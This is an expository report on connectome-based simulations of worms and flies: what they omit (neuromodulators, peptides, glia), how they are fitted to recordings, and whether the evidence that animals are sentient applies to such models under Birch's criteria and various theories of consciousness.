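LICONN's results so far come from mice. Worms are harder to label because their tough outer layer blocks the labels. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a protocol that expands worms up to 20-fold and resolves details as small as 25 nanometers, but biologists still struggle to make it work reliably.

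Gene-expression atlases can help add receptors to the models. The worm's atlas is the main source for its peptide map, and Lappalainen and colleagues took most of the signs in their model of the fly's motion circuit from similar data. An atlas shows which cells could respond to serotonin. This matters because moving a serotonin receptor to different cells changed how long a worm slowed down. But an atlas does not show how strongly a cell responds.

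*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes using machine learning to estimate the missing numbers. Experimenters would record how synapses and pieces of neurons respond in a sample of tissue, then image the same sample with molecular labels. A program trained on many pairs of recordings and images would estimate a synapse's strength and timing from its image alone, with a range of uncertainty. Experimenters would not have to record from every circuit they wanted to simulate, because the program would learn about components that recur in many circuits.

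The proposal's large practical problem, as Kording and colleagues acknowledge, is that the paired data don't exist. They estimate that the program would need measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse under several conditions. They suggest testing it first on the retina, whose inputs and outputs are well known, and accept that the program fails if it cannot work there. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, similarly argue that a model of the whole worm would require several kinds of experiment on each of many animals.

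It is harder to add which modulators were acting when the animal died. The brain has to be dead before anyone can slice or expand it, and the image does not show this activity. It can show the receptors, the transporters and the enzymes that make each modulator. If experimenters vary the modulators while collecting the training data, a program might learn to predict how each synapse would change in a given state, but it still couldn't determine which state the animal had been in. For most purposes this hardly matters, since a modeler can start a simulated fly in either a frightened or a calm state. It would matter to somebody who wanted to continue a particular animal's experience from the point where it stopped.

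### Fitting worm models to recordings

A modeler can also work backwards by recording a living animal's neurons and searching for the settings that reproduce their activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does this for neurons that help control the worm's crawling. The activity $x_i$ of each neuron changes like this:

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta \sum_j G_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j)$$

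The first term is the neuron's intrinsic dynamics, which tend to hold its activity at one of two levels. The second is current through gap junctions, whose relative strengths $G_{ij}$ come from the connectome. The third is input through chemical synapses, where $\sigma(x_j)$ equals the sending neuron's activity if that is positive and zero otherwise. The connectome determines which weights $w_{ij}$ may differ from zero, but their sizes and signs come from the recordings. The model also copies from the recordings, rather than simulates, the activity of a second group of neurons that send signals to these cells, so it includes any effect that peptides or monoamines had on that second group.

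Other fitted models have different weaknesses. BAAIWorm, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its builders fitted the properties of the synapses so that correlations between neurons matched recordings. They did not strictly require each neuron to act according to its known transmitter, so the model could match the recordings even with some synapses of the wrong sign. Simeon and colleagues left out biological detail altogether and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict up to about 20 seconds of activity. By the team's scaling estimate, predicting two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, and two minutes is still only a quarter of a worm's average bout of dwelling.

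The best result so far comes from Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and others at Princeton. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, they fitted a model to recordings by Randi and colleagues, who had activated one neuron at a time. The model uses simple linear equations with some random noise, and allows a connection only where the connectome has one. The team then activated each simulated neuron and compared the responses of the others with those in worms not used for fitting.

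The model predicted these responses 92% as well as the worms' own reproducibility allowed. This score is sensible because worms differ, and no model can predict their differences from an average. If responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, 92% would mean a correlation of about 0.46 between predicted and measured responses. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse even though their weights were also fitted, which answers Liu's objection to most comparisons of this kind. Allowing connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

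This is the strongest evidence against chemistry outside the synapses playing a large role in the worm. In 2023 the same laboratory had found that the wiring predicted responses poorly, even with fitted weights. The difference suggests that the poor predictions were partly due to the equations in the earlier simulation. Leifer told The Transmitter that most signaling happens "along the wires" (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*).

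Creamer is more cautious about single connections, where he thinks signals outside the wiring may be very important. He told The Transmitter that differences between animals could also make such signals look rarer than they are. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* found considerable differences in activity among 24 worms, even though all were held in the same type of chamber and received similar stimulation. The Princeton team plans to use sensors that detect peptides, and Leifer also wants to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger, and see which responses change.

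The result is also poor evidence that the peptides do little, because the recorded worms had working peptides and the fitted weights can include the peptides' effects. For example, RID affects three types of sensory neuron mainly through chemicals released from vesicles, but some worms also have weak wired routes between RID and those neurons. A fitting program could match the recordings by making such a route much stronger than it really is. Adding peptide connections to the model would then improve nothing, because the wired connections would already account for the peptides' effects.

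The mutants that cannot release vesicles properly would be a good test. They have nearly the same wiring as normal worms but respond differently. A model with one fixed set of weights predicts the same responses for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

### A weight that changes with chemistry

The following equations are an illustration, not a published model. Let the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ depend on the levels $c_m$ of several modulators:

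$$w_{ij}(t) = s_{ij}\, N_{ij}\, q_{ij}\left(1 + \sum_m a_{im}\, c_m(t)\right)$$

$$\frac{dc_m}{dt} = \sum_k r_{mk}\, f_k(t) - \frac{c_m}{T_m}$$

In the second equation, the level of modulator $m$ rises whenever a neuron that releases it fires, then falls slowly. The firing rate of neuron $k$ is $f_k$.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where a modeler could get it |
|---|---|---|
| $N_{ij}$ | Number of synapses | The connectome |
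| $s_{ij}$ | Excitation or inhibition | Predicted transmitter, plus receptor data |
| $q_{ij}$ | Strength of one synapse | Recordings, perhaps molecular labels |
| $a_{im}$ | Effect of the modulator on inputs to neuron $i$ | Receptor atlas for which cells, experiments for how much |
| $r_{mk}$ | Amount released per spike | Gene expression for which cells, experiments for how much |
| $T_m$ | How long the modulator lasts | Experiments in living tissue |
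| $c_m(t)$ | Present level of the modulator | Sensors in a living animal, or the second equation |

Suppose neuron A makes 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron B and another 20 onto neuron C, each with the strength of 0.275 mV from the Shiu model. There is one modulator, a chemical released in danger. It has an effect of +1 on inputs to B and −0.8 on inputs to C. (These effects, like the other numbers below, are invented.)

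| | Weight from A to B | Weight from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Calm animal, $c = 0$ | 5.5 mV | 5.5 mV |
| Alarmed animal, $c = 1$ | 11 mV | 1.1 mV |
| One fit to equal amounts of both | 8.25 mV | 3.3 mV |

A modeler who records only calm animals will find weights of 5.5 and 5.5, and one who records only alarmed animals will find 11 and 1.1. Each simulation will perfectly match the animals it was based on. Neither modeler needs to know that the chemical exists, because the fit combines $q$, $a$ and $c$ into one number. But the weights in each simulation are fixed, so the first simulated animal keeps its calm weights when something frightens it, and the second stays alarmed forever. A modeler who mixes the two sets of recordings gets an average that is wrong in both states.

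With separate recordings, the modeler can calculate the chemical's effect on B from the ratio of 11 to 5.5 and its effect on C from the ratio of 1.1 to 5.5. The modeler could then switch the simulation from calm to alarmed by hand, but the simulation also needs the second equation to switch itself. If each spike of a neuron that releases the chemical adds 0.01 to the level $c$, and $T$ is 60 seconds, ten seconds of firing at ten spikes a second raises $c$ to 0.92 and the weight onto B to 10.6 mV. A minute after the neuron stops firing, the weight is still 7.4 mV. The alarm outlasts the activity that caused it, as the females' aggression did in Chiu and colleagues' experiments.

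In real nervous systems, modulators also change a neuron's own ion channels, as in the crab's stomach ganglion, and their effects aren't always additive, as with the worm's serotonin receptors.

The model fitted to calm animals simulates their behavior well, but it doesn't emulate even calm animals, because it doesn't include what would cause the weights to change.

### Fly models with dopamine

Programmers have begun to add such causes, starting with dopamine in the fly. Asis lists four public programs from 2026 that add some form of learning to models built from fly connectomes, though none has come with a written study. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for neuromodulation, a model with only dopamine is one step above a model with no neuromodulation. The higher steps require several interacting modulators, and then feedback between them.

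After learning about one odor, Asis's own model learned about a second at 85.5% of the strength that an untrained model reached, and it kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. Asis then connected the model to a simulated body in a corridor with an odor source. When dopamine followed the odor, the simulated fly's walking speed fell from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimeters a second.

To reverse the learning, Asis used a rule based on measurements in flies. Dopamine weakens the active synapses if it arrives with or after an odor and strengthens them if it arrives before. With this rule, the simulated fly recovered its speed when Asis reversed the order, and it unlearned and relearned in all four cycles. With a rule that could only weaken synapses, it recovered less than half its speed the first time and almost none after that. The more realistic dopamine rule made the model more flexible,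 but Asis did not compare these cycles with the behavior of living flies, so it is not yet clear that the model's predictions improved.

Some of the results depend on modeling choices unrelated to dopamine. Asis dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses. In one run, learning the second odor weakened the first memory 2.3 times as much as an equal period without training. When Asis restored the weak connections, the ratio fell to 0.67. We therefore can't tell from the model whether a new memory in the fly interferes with an old one.

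The simulated response to reward is even less certain. Christie and colleagues reported that in the same basic model, with stronger synapses, sugar activates roughly 200 of the fly's 307 reward-related dopamine neurons. Asis repeated their protocol but activated at most 17. The difference may come from a setting that Christie's team did not publish. Anyone hoping to find something like pleasure in a simulated fly would presumably start with these neurons.

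A more complicated model is also not necessarily better. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that the Shiu model made good predictions about sensorimotor circuits without any neuromodulation. To be worth adding, modulators would have to improve predictions of behavior that changes with hunger, danger or experience, which the original model does little to explain.

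### A plan for peptides in the worm

The most detailed proposal for peptides comes from OpenWorm, a community project that has worked on a simulated worm since 2011. OpenWorm's *DD006 Neuropeptidergic Connectome Integration* (2026) describes how to add all 31,479 links in one version of the peptide map. When calcium in a simulated neuron passes a threshold, the neuron releases its peptides, which take 10 to 100 seconds to clear. The peptides activate receptors on other cells, and the receptors multiply the conductance of those cells' ion channels by a factor of 0.5 to 3. This resembles the illustration above, except that the peptides change the channels.

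Most of the numbers are guesses. The signal that reaches a cell falls with distance as $e^{-d/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 5, 20 or 100 micrometers, depending on the type of link. A cell 50 micrometers away would receive 8% of the signal if $\lambda$ is 20 micrometers and 61% if it is 100. The first version would also give every peptide the same affinity for its receptor. OpenWorm suggests predicting the differences in affinity with protein-modeling software, but the measurements by Beets and colleagues would probably be a better place to start. The builders must also supply the sign of each link.

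The plan's best feature is its test. OpenWorm would run the simulation with and without peptides, then compare that difference with the difference between normal worms and the mutants that release vesicles poorly. It would count a correlation above 0.3 as success, which is a modest goal because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The simulation would also have to reproduce, to within 30%, the effects of removing at least three peptides.

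The test needs some changes. Because the mutation also affects monoamines, a model with only peptides shouldn't match the whole difference. The sample code also calculates correlations between the simulated neurons' activity, whereas Randi and colleagues measured how each neuron responded when experimenters activated another. OpenWorm could fix this by activating its simulated neurons one at a time, as Creamer's team did. In February 2026 the plan was still a proposal, and the programs for checking its results did not exist.

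### What a model with glia would need

Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation needs glia. The zebrafish experiments would support trying to add them. A modeler could give each astrocyte a slowly changing calcium level, link it to noradrenaline and adenosine as in the fish, and use recordings to fit the astrocytes' sensitivity.

Such a simulated fish would probably struggle for a while and then give up. If the modeler had fitted it only to data from untreated fish, the drug experiments would be a fair test. Blocking the adenosine receptors in the simulation, as caffeine does in real fish, should make the simulated fish less passive. But the model would not reproduce ketamine's lasting effect unless the modeler also let the astrocytes become less sensitive after a long period of activity.

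## Whether evidence that an animal feels applies to its wiring diagram

A simulated zebrafish that struggled and then gave up would share one suggestive behavior with living zebrafish. Anyone who thought the living fish could despair might then worry about the simulated one. People who worry about simulated flies can point to growing evidence that living flies feel pain. But there is a simple argument that most of this evidence does not apply to a connectome-only model:

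1. The evidence that flies feel consists mainly of what living flies can do, such as learn to avoid an odor that came with a shock.
2. Many of these abilities depend on parts that a connectome-only model lacks, such as neuromodulators and synapses that change.
3. The model therefore lacks the abilities, or has substitutes that a programmer added.
4. An ability is evidence of feeling only in a system that has it, and that has it for roughly the same reasons as the animal.
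5. Most of the evidence that flies feel therefore does not apply to the model.

The conclusion is only about evidence. The model might still feel something.

Experiments on several animals support the claim that such abilities depend on the parts a wiring diagram leaves out. Mice, crayfish and bumblebees behaved differently when experimenters blocked a chemical signal and left the wiring intact. But the claim does not hold for every chemical, because worms lacking many of their peptides fled from a shock for longer than normal worms did.

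The requirement that the model have an ability "for roughly the same reasons" is more controversial. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, accept evidence from octopuses, whose brains are organized very differently from ours. They point out that an octopus's eye is also very different from a mammal's, which is no reason to think octopuses can't see. Someone could defend a simulation in the same way. But octopuses did not evolve to pass tests for pain, whereas a programmer may give a simulated fly a behavior because real flies show it.

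Even a very incomplete copy gets some support from evidence about the original. Let $a$ be the probability that flies feel. Let $p$ be the probability that the model feels if flies do, and $q$ the probability that it feels if they don't. Then

$$P(\text{model feels}) = a\,p + (1 - a)\,q$$

If new experiments on living flies raise $a$, the probability that the model feels rises by $p - q$ times as much, assuming the experiments bear on the model only by showing whether flies feel. Suppose they raise $a$ from 20% to 50%, and $q$ is 1%. For a faithful emulation with a $p$ of 80%, the probability of feeling rises from 16.8% to 40.5%. For a connectome-only model with a $p$ of 10%, it rises from 2.8% to 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument about missing parts is an argument for a small $p$.

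### Eight criteria for sentience

Birch and colleagues wrote their review for the British government when it was deciding which invertebrates a new animal welfare law should cover. The law now covers octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The review uses eight criteria for sentience, none of which is conclusive alone. The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. High confidence on at least three criteria counts as substantial evidence of sentience, at least five as strong evidence, and at least seven as very strong evidence.

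In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the same criteria to insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight with high or very high confidence, according to a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, compared with five for crabs.

The table lists what would remain of each criterion in a model with fixed synapses and no neuromodulation, like that of Shiu and colleagues. The verdicts are this report's analysis, not published results.

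| Criterion | Verdict for the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors sensitive to harmful stimuli | Partly kept | The map can include the cells, but the programmer decides what makes them fire |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate the senses | Largely kept | Their wiring is in the map |
| 3. Pathways from the receptors to those regions | Largely kept | The map shows the chemical synapses along the way |
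| 4. Responses to harm that change with the animal's own chemicals, or with drugs such as painkillers | Lost | The model has no receptors for them to act on |
| 5. Flexible trade-offs between harm and reward | Mostly lost | The model has no hunger or other changing needs |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured part of the body | Not yet testable | The model has no injuries |
| 7. Learning to associate things with harm | Lost | The synapses are fixed |
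| 8. Seeking out painkillers when injured | Lost | Painkillers have no effect on the model |

The fourth criterion is the one most clearly lost in a wiring diagram. A 1991 list of criteria required receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. Birch and colleagues dropped that requirement because invertebrates may use other chemicals for the same purpose. An animal can now meet the criterion if its own transmitters adjust its response to harm, or if a drug such as an anesthetic, a painkiller or an anti-anxiety drug does so.

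The inhibitory neurons in a connectome-only model are arguably a transmitter system too. If a neuron in the brain reduces the response to harm through fast synapses, the model could reproduce that, and so might meet a small part of the criterion. It would not reproduce the effects of drugs, or of a peptide that spreads to distant cells.

Trade-offs are a more complicated case. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Headless flies also jump, but hunger makes no difference to them, so the trade-off seems to involve the brain. The Shiu model includes the brain but not hunger. It contains something like a trade-off, since bitter taste suppresses its response to sugar. But Birch and colleagues exclude behavior explainable as one stimulus inhibiting a reflex to another, because even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, show such behavior.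 They want evidence that the animal weighs harm and reward on a common scale.

Self-protection is harder to judge. In the model, touch on the antennae activates the neurons for cleaning them, so the model can retain responses aimed at a particular part of the body. But a living animal can guard a wound for hours, and a simulation would need some lasting record of the injury to do the same.

A model built from a connectome can learn if a programmer adds a rule for changing its synapses, as Asis did. Even in animals, simple learning is only modest evidence of feeling, because people seem to learn some associations unconsciously. Birch and colleagues consider other kinds of learning stronger evidence, such as learning to link two events separated by a gap in time.

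Losing the last criterion makes little practical difference for flies. Meghan Barrett, commenting on the summary by Barrett and colleagues, says there are almost no real data on whether insects value painkillers.

The living fly's score of six therefore falls to three at most, and those three concern only the anatomy of its nervous system. Under a literal reading of the grading scheme, this would still be substantial evidence of sentience, which can't be right because a dead fly also has the receptors and the pathways. In a living animal, anatomy supports the other evidence because it helps explain the animal's behavior. The scheme wasn't meant for a copy of the anatomy alone, and its designers describe it as approximate even for animals.

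A wiring diagram can also make an animal look less capable than it is. Barrett cites work by Elizabeth Irvine concluding that the worm *C. elegans* fails the second criterion, and adds that we can be fairly confident of this because the worm's connectome is complete. But Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes a single neuron that helps the worm steer by smell. One part of the neuron's axon tracks the position of the head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the odor, and the cell combines the two. The wiring diagram doesn't show this. Irvine may still be right, since one cell is not an integrating brain region, but the complete connectome is weaker evidence for her conclusion than it seems.

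### A fly's walk from a worm's wiring

An observer who knew nothing about how a simulation worked might still take lifelike behavior as evidence of feeling. *The digital sphinx*, in which a worm's wiring drives a fly's body, warns against this. The body's 148 sensors measure the positions and movements of its parts, and the researchers randomly assigned these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A neuron that senses a chemical in the living worm might therefore receive the angle of a leg joint.

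At the other end, an artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by rewarding it when the joints moved like those of real walking flies, and left the worm's synapses unchanged. The simulated animal then walked very realistically, although a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

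The researchers conclude that a model can behave like an animal without working like one. They say a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's wiring, but they did not test this. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, told The Transmitter more cautiously that any random network attached to Eon's fly body in this way might produce walking. Walking may be an unusually easy case. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* suspected that it would be harder to make the worm's wiring steer by sight or keep track of a direction.

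The same reviewer asked how the team would have known its model was meaningless if it had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. The walk alone would not have shown this. The team would have had to shuffle the wiring, silence particular neurons and compare the results with living flies, or put the simulated fly in situations the artificial network had not been trained on. Shiu and colleagues did some of this for feeding and grooming, so their evidence is much better than a realistic video.

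This matters for Birch's advice on simulated brains. He worries about what he calls gaming, in which a system shows signs of sentience because its design or training was aimed at producing them. One of his examples is a robot patient at Imperial College London that makes human expressions of pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. These expressions are good evidence of pain in people, but not in the robot, because its designers programmed it to make them. Large language models raise a similar problem because they learn from text full of expressions of human feeling.

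Birch thinks the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations, whose behavior we should take "at face value". That seems right if the emulated brain produces the behavior by itself. His view doesn't hold for the sphinx, whose artificial network learned to imitate living flies, and it wouldn't hold for a simulated fly that tended its wounds because a programmer had written a routine for it. When a simulation combines a connectome with trained or hand-written parts, an observer has to find out which part produced a behavior before treating that behavior as evidence of feeling.

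### Four views of simulated flies

The best argument for Mineault's view that virtual flies are not conscious is that everything these simulations do can be explained without feeling. They mostly compute very large sums of synapse counts, and nobody worries about other programs that add up numbers. Mineault's view is sensible guidance for a public alarmed by talk of tortured flies, but it is too strong as a statement of fact, because nobody knows how much of a fly's brain a model can leave out before any feeling stops.

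Michael Andregg, the founder of Eon Systems, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he called the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" and said that nobody knows what it experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously. He later described uploading as a matter of degree. If feeling also comes in degrees, a partial copy might have a little of it, and the feeding and grooming circuits in Eon's fly make correct predictions about real flies.

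Webb thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but he offers a better reason for taking a partial copy seriously. A brick wall consists of bricks, mortar and a pattern, and he thinks the pattern of a fly's neurons likewise captures something essential about the fly. This has some appeal, but a fly has other patterns besides its synapses, such as the arrangement of receptors across its cells, which the connectome doesn't record.

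Preserving Hope objects that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was the Shiu model, and so is any brain model that includes data on connections. The objection is about the word "upload", but it also applies to experience. Eon added a virtual body and a feedback loop to an existing brain model. Unless those additions determine whether the fly has experiences, anyone who takes that possibility seriously should have been worrying about the Shiu model since 2024. Philip Shiu told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call Eon's fly "a digital twin or an embodied model".

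In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who also advises Eon, proposes that researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would therefore get the same care as a laboratory mouse. He reasons that little is lost by treating an unfeeling copy kindly, while mistreating a copy that feels could be terrible. He allows exceptions where there is good reason to think a particular mental property is missing.

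A connectome-only model falls outside this proposal because it is not an emulation. Even if it counted as one, the exception would cover much of what it lacks. For example, a simulated fly with fixed synapses can't come to dread an odor. The proposal would start to apply as modelers add the missing parts, but it sets no clear point at which a partial model becomes an emulation. A cautious laboratory might apply it one ability at a time, for example by treating punishment as possibly unpleasant once the model learns from it by the same steps as a fly.

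In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) replaces the question of whether a system is sentient with the practical question of whether it is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A sentience candidate has a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there is enough evidence to help people design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but more research might plausibly make it a candidate. Birch counts adult insects as candidates and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

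Birch would consider an emulated insect a sentience candidate if it produced the same pattern of behavior that made the living insect one. He accepts that sentience might depend on small-scale processes that behavior doesn't reveal, but thinks it would be too risky to dismiss the emulation on that basis. He also said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the animal is more likely to be sentient than its software copy.

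Today's connectome-only fly models fail Birch's test because they reproduce only a small part of the living fly's behavior. The test also makes it less important to settle which omissions matter. If flies need neuromodulators to weigh heat against hunger, a model without them can't make that trade-off and will fail the test, so nobody has to decide whether neuromodulators are part of feeling. The test would miss a part that affected feeling but never behavior, though it is hard to see how anyone could identify such a part in a fly.

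### What different theories imply about the missing parts

Theories of consciousness disagree about how small $p$ should be, and it is smallest for those that tie feeling to the brain's chemistry or the body's needs. *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, traced basic emotions such as fear and rage to old circuits below the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. Neuropeptides and other modulators play a large role in these circuits. Birch told 80,000 Hours that Panksepp thought such circuits were enough for basic emotions, even without the cortex. If flies have anything comparable, a model with only their fast synapses would lack much of what Panksepp considered important.

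Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who builds on Panksepp's work, argues in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) that feelings register how well an organism is meeting its needs. Hunger feels bad because the body's energy is too low, and modulators released from the brainstem adjust how strongly the brain responds. On this theory, adding neuropeptides to a simulated fly would not be enough to make it feel. The Shiu model has no store of energy that can run down, so nothing can go well or badly for it. Solms does think an artificial system could feel, and he has proposed building one with needs of its own. A fuller simulation with a body to maintain might therefore feel.

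The omissions matter less on Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's account. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), they argue that an insect's brain combines its senses, its memory and the state of its body into a single model of the moving animal in its surroundings. The vertebrate midbrain does something similar, and they think such a model is enough for subjective experience. Birch told 80,000 Hours that the central complex of bees works much like the vertebrate midbrain. The central complex contains the compass, one of the circuits that connectome-only models simulate best.

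Even so, Barron and Klein's theory gives only limited support for sentience in a connectome-only model. The compass tracks a direction, a small part of a model of the animal in its surroundings, and the simulations largely omit the state of the body. The theory is also about having a point of view, and a simulated fly could conceivably have one without anything feeling good or bad to it. It would then not be sentient in the sense used here. Barron and Klein doubt that nematodes have the right kind of brain organization, so on their theory even a perfect worm simulation with all its peptides would probably feel nothing.

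Birch also takes seriously theories on which only the large-scale organization of a system matters. The best known is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a central system that broadcasts it to many others, such as those for memory, evaluation and planning. On this theory, missing chemistry would matter only if the broadcast depended on it. In the Shiu model, the strongest sugar signal leaves more than 99% of neurons silent, which does not look like a broadcast. Better settings might produce a broadcast without any neuropeptides, but to be sentient the model would also need some way of representing things as good or bad.

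In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with the way living bodies regulate themselves to stay alive. A computer can simulate a storm in great detail without getting wet, and it might simulate a fly just as closely without feeling anything. Adding glia and neuropeptides would make the simulation more accurate without making it alive. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this. If he is right, $p$ is tiny even for a complete emulation, and the argument about missing parts has the right conclusion even though the missing parts hardly matter.

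An experiment could not easily distinguish Seth's view from the view that simulations merely leave too much out. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed replacing part of a person's brain with a chip that does the same job. If the person then stopped having visual experiences, for example, that would be evidence that the material matters. Birch replies that the chip might have failed to copy some small-scale process inside the neurons. Any change of material also changes many such processes, so an experimenter would have to match every one before concluding that the material matters. The same difficulty would arise if we somehow learned that an emulated fly felt nothing.

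### Missing chemistry and missing feeling

What a connectome-only model leaves out overlaps at most partly with the machinery of affect, and the five-step argument does not claim that the two match exactly. Much of what the model omits has no special connection with affect. For example, gap junctions keep a fly's wing power steady, and ion channels help a crab chew. The map also includes much of what may contribute to affect, such as the dopamine neurons that respond to punishment and the output neurons that make a fly approach or avoid an odor. In mice, the lasting aggressive state seems to depend on connections between neurons as well as on neuropeptides.

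There is better support for the narrower claim that lasting or flexible responses to danger and reward seem to need the parts that connectome-only models leave out more often than quick reflexes do. This claim is enough for the five-step argument, because the better tests of sentience measure flexible behavior and exclude reflexes.

Researchers choose flexible behavior as evidence of feeling because reflexes are unconvincing, and neuromodulators are one of the main ways nervous systems make behavior flexible. The evidence would therefore overlap with the chemistry missing from a connectome even if neuromodulators had nothing else to do with feeling, so the overlap is not enough to show that feeling consists of neuromodulation.

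The lost evidence is also a poor reason to conclude that the model feels nothing. Birch points out that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, but only if the search would probably have found the thing had it been there. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds of feeling} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fails the test if it feels})}{P(\text{fails the test if it doesn't})}$$

A model with no drug receptors will fail a test with painkillers whether or not it feels, so failing does not change the odds that it feels. Tests of learning have a similar problem when a model's synapses are fixed. People who cannot form new memories still feel pain, so an inability to learn does not rule out feeling. The low probability that a connectome-only model feels comes mostly from the lack of good reasons to think it does, and hardly at all from the tests it fails.

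The body's own opioids reduce pain, and people still feel pain when a drug blocks their opioid receptors. If a simulated fly somehow felt pain but lacked the fly's chemical means of reducing it, the pain might be more intense or last longer. There is no evidence that this happens in any simulation, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the loss of the fourth criterion as reassuring.

The criteria for pain in animals don't apply in the same way to connectome-only models. A reader of the summary by Barrett and colleagues asked how rocks would score on the eight criteria. Barrett answered that good evidence that a rock fails all eight would make pain unlikely, whereas a lack of evidence would leave the question open. For some criteria, there is good evidence that a connectome-only model fails, because anyone who reads its code can see that it has no drug receptors and no way to learn.

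But failing a test is more informative about an animal than about a model. In animals, the abilities on the list probably tend to occur together, because a creature that feels pain can use it to learn, guard its wounds and weigh risks. An animal that can do none of these things probably doesn't feel pain. In a simulation, a programmer can switch off learning with one line of code and leave everything else unchanged, including whatever might produce a feeling.
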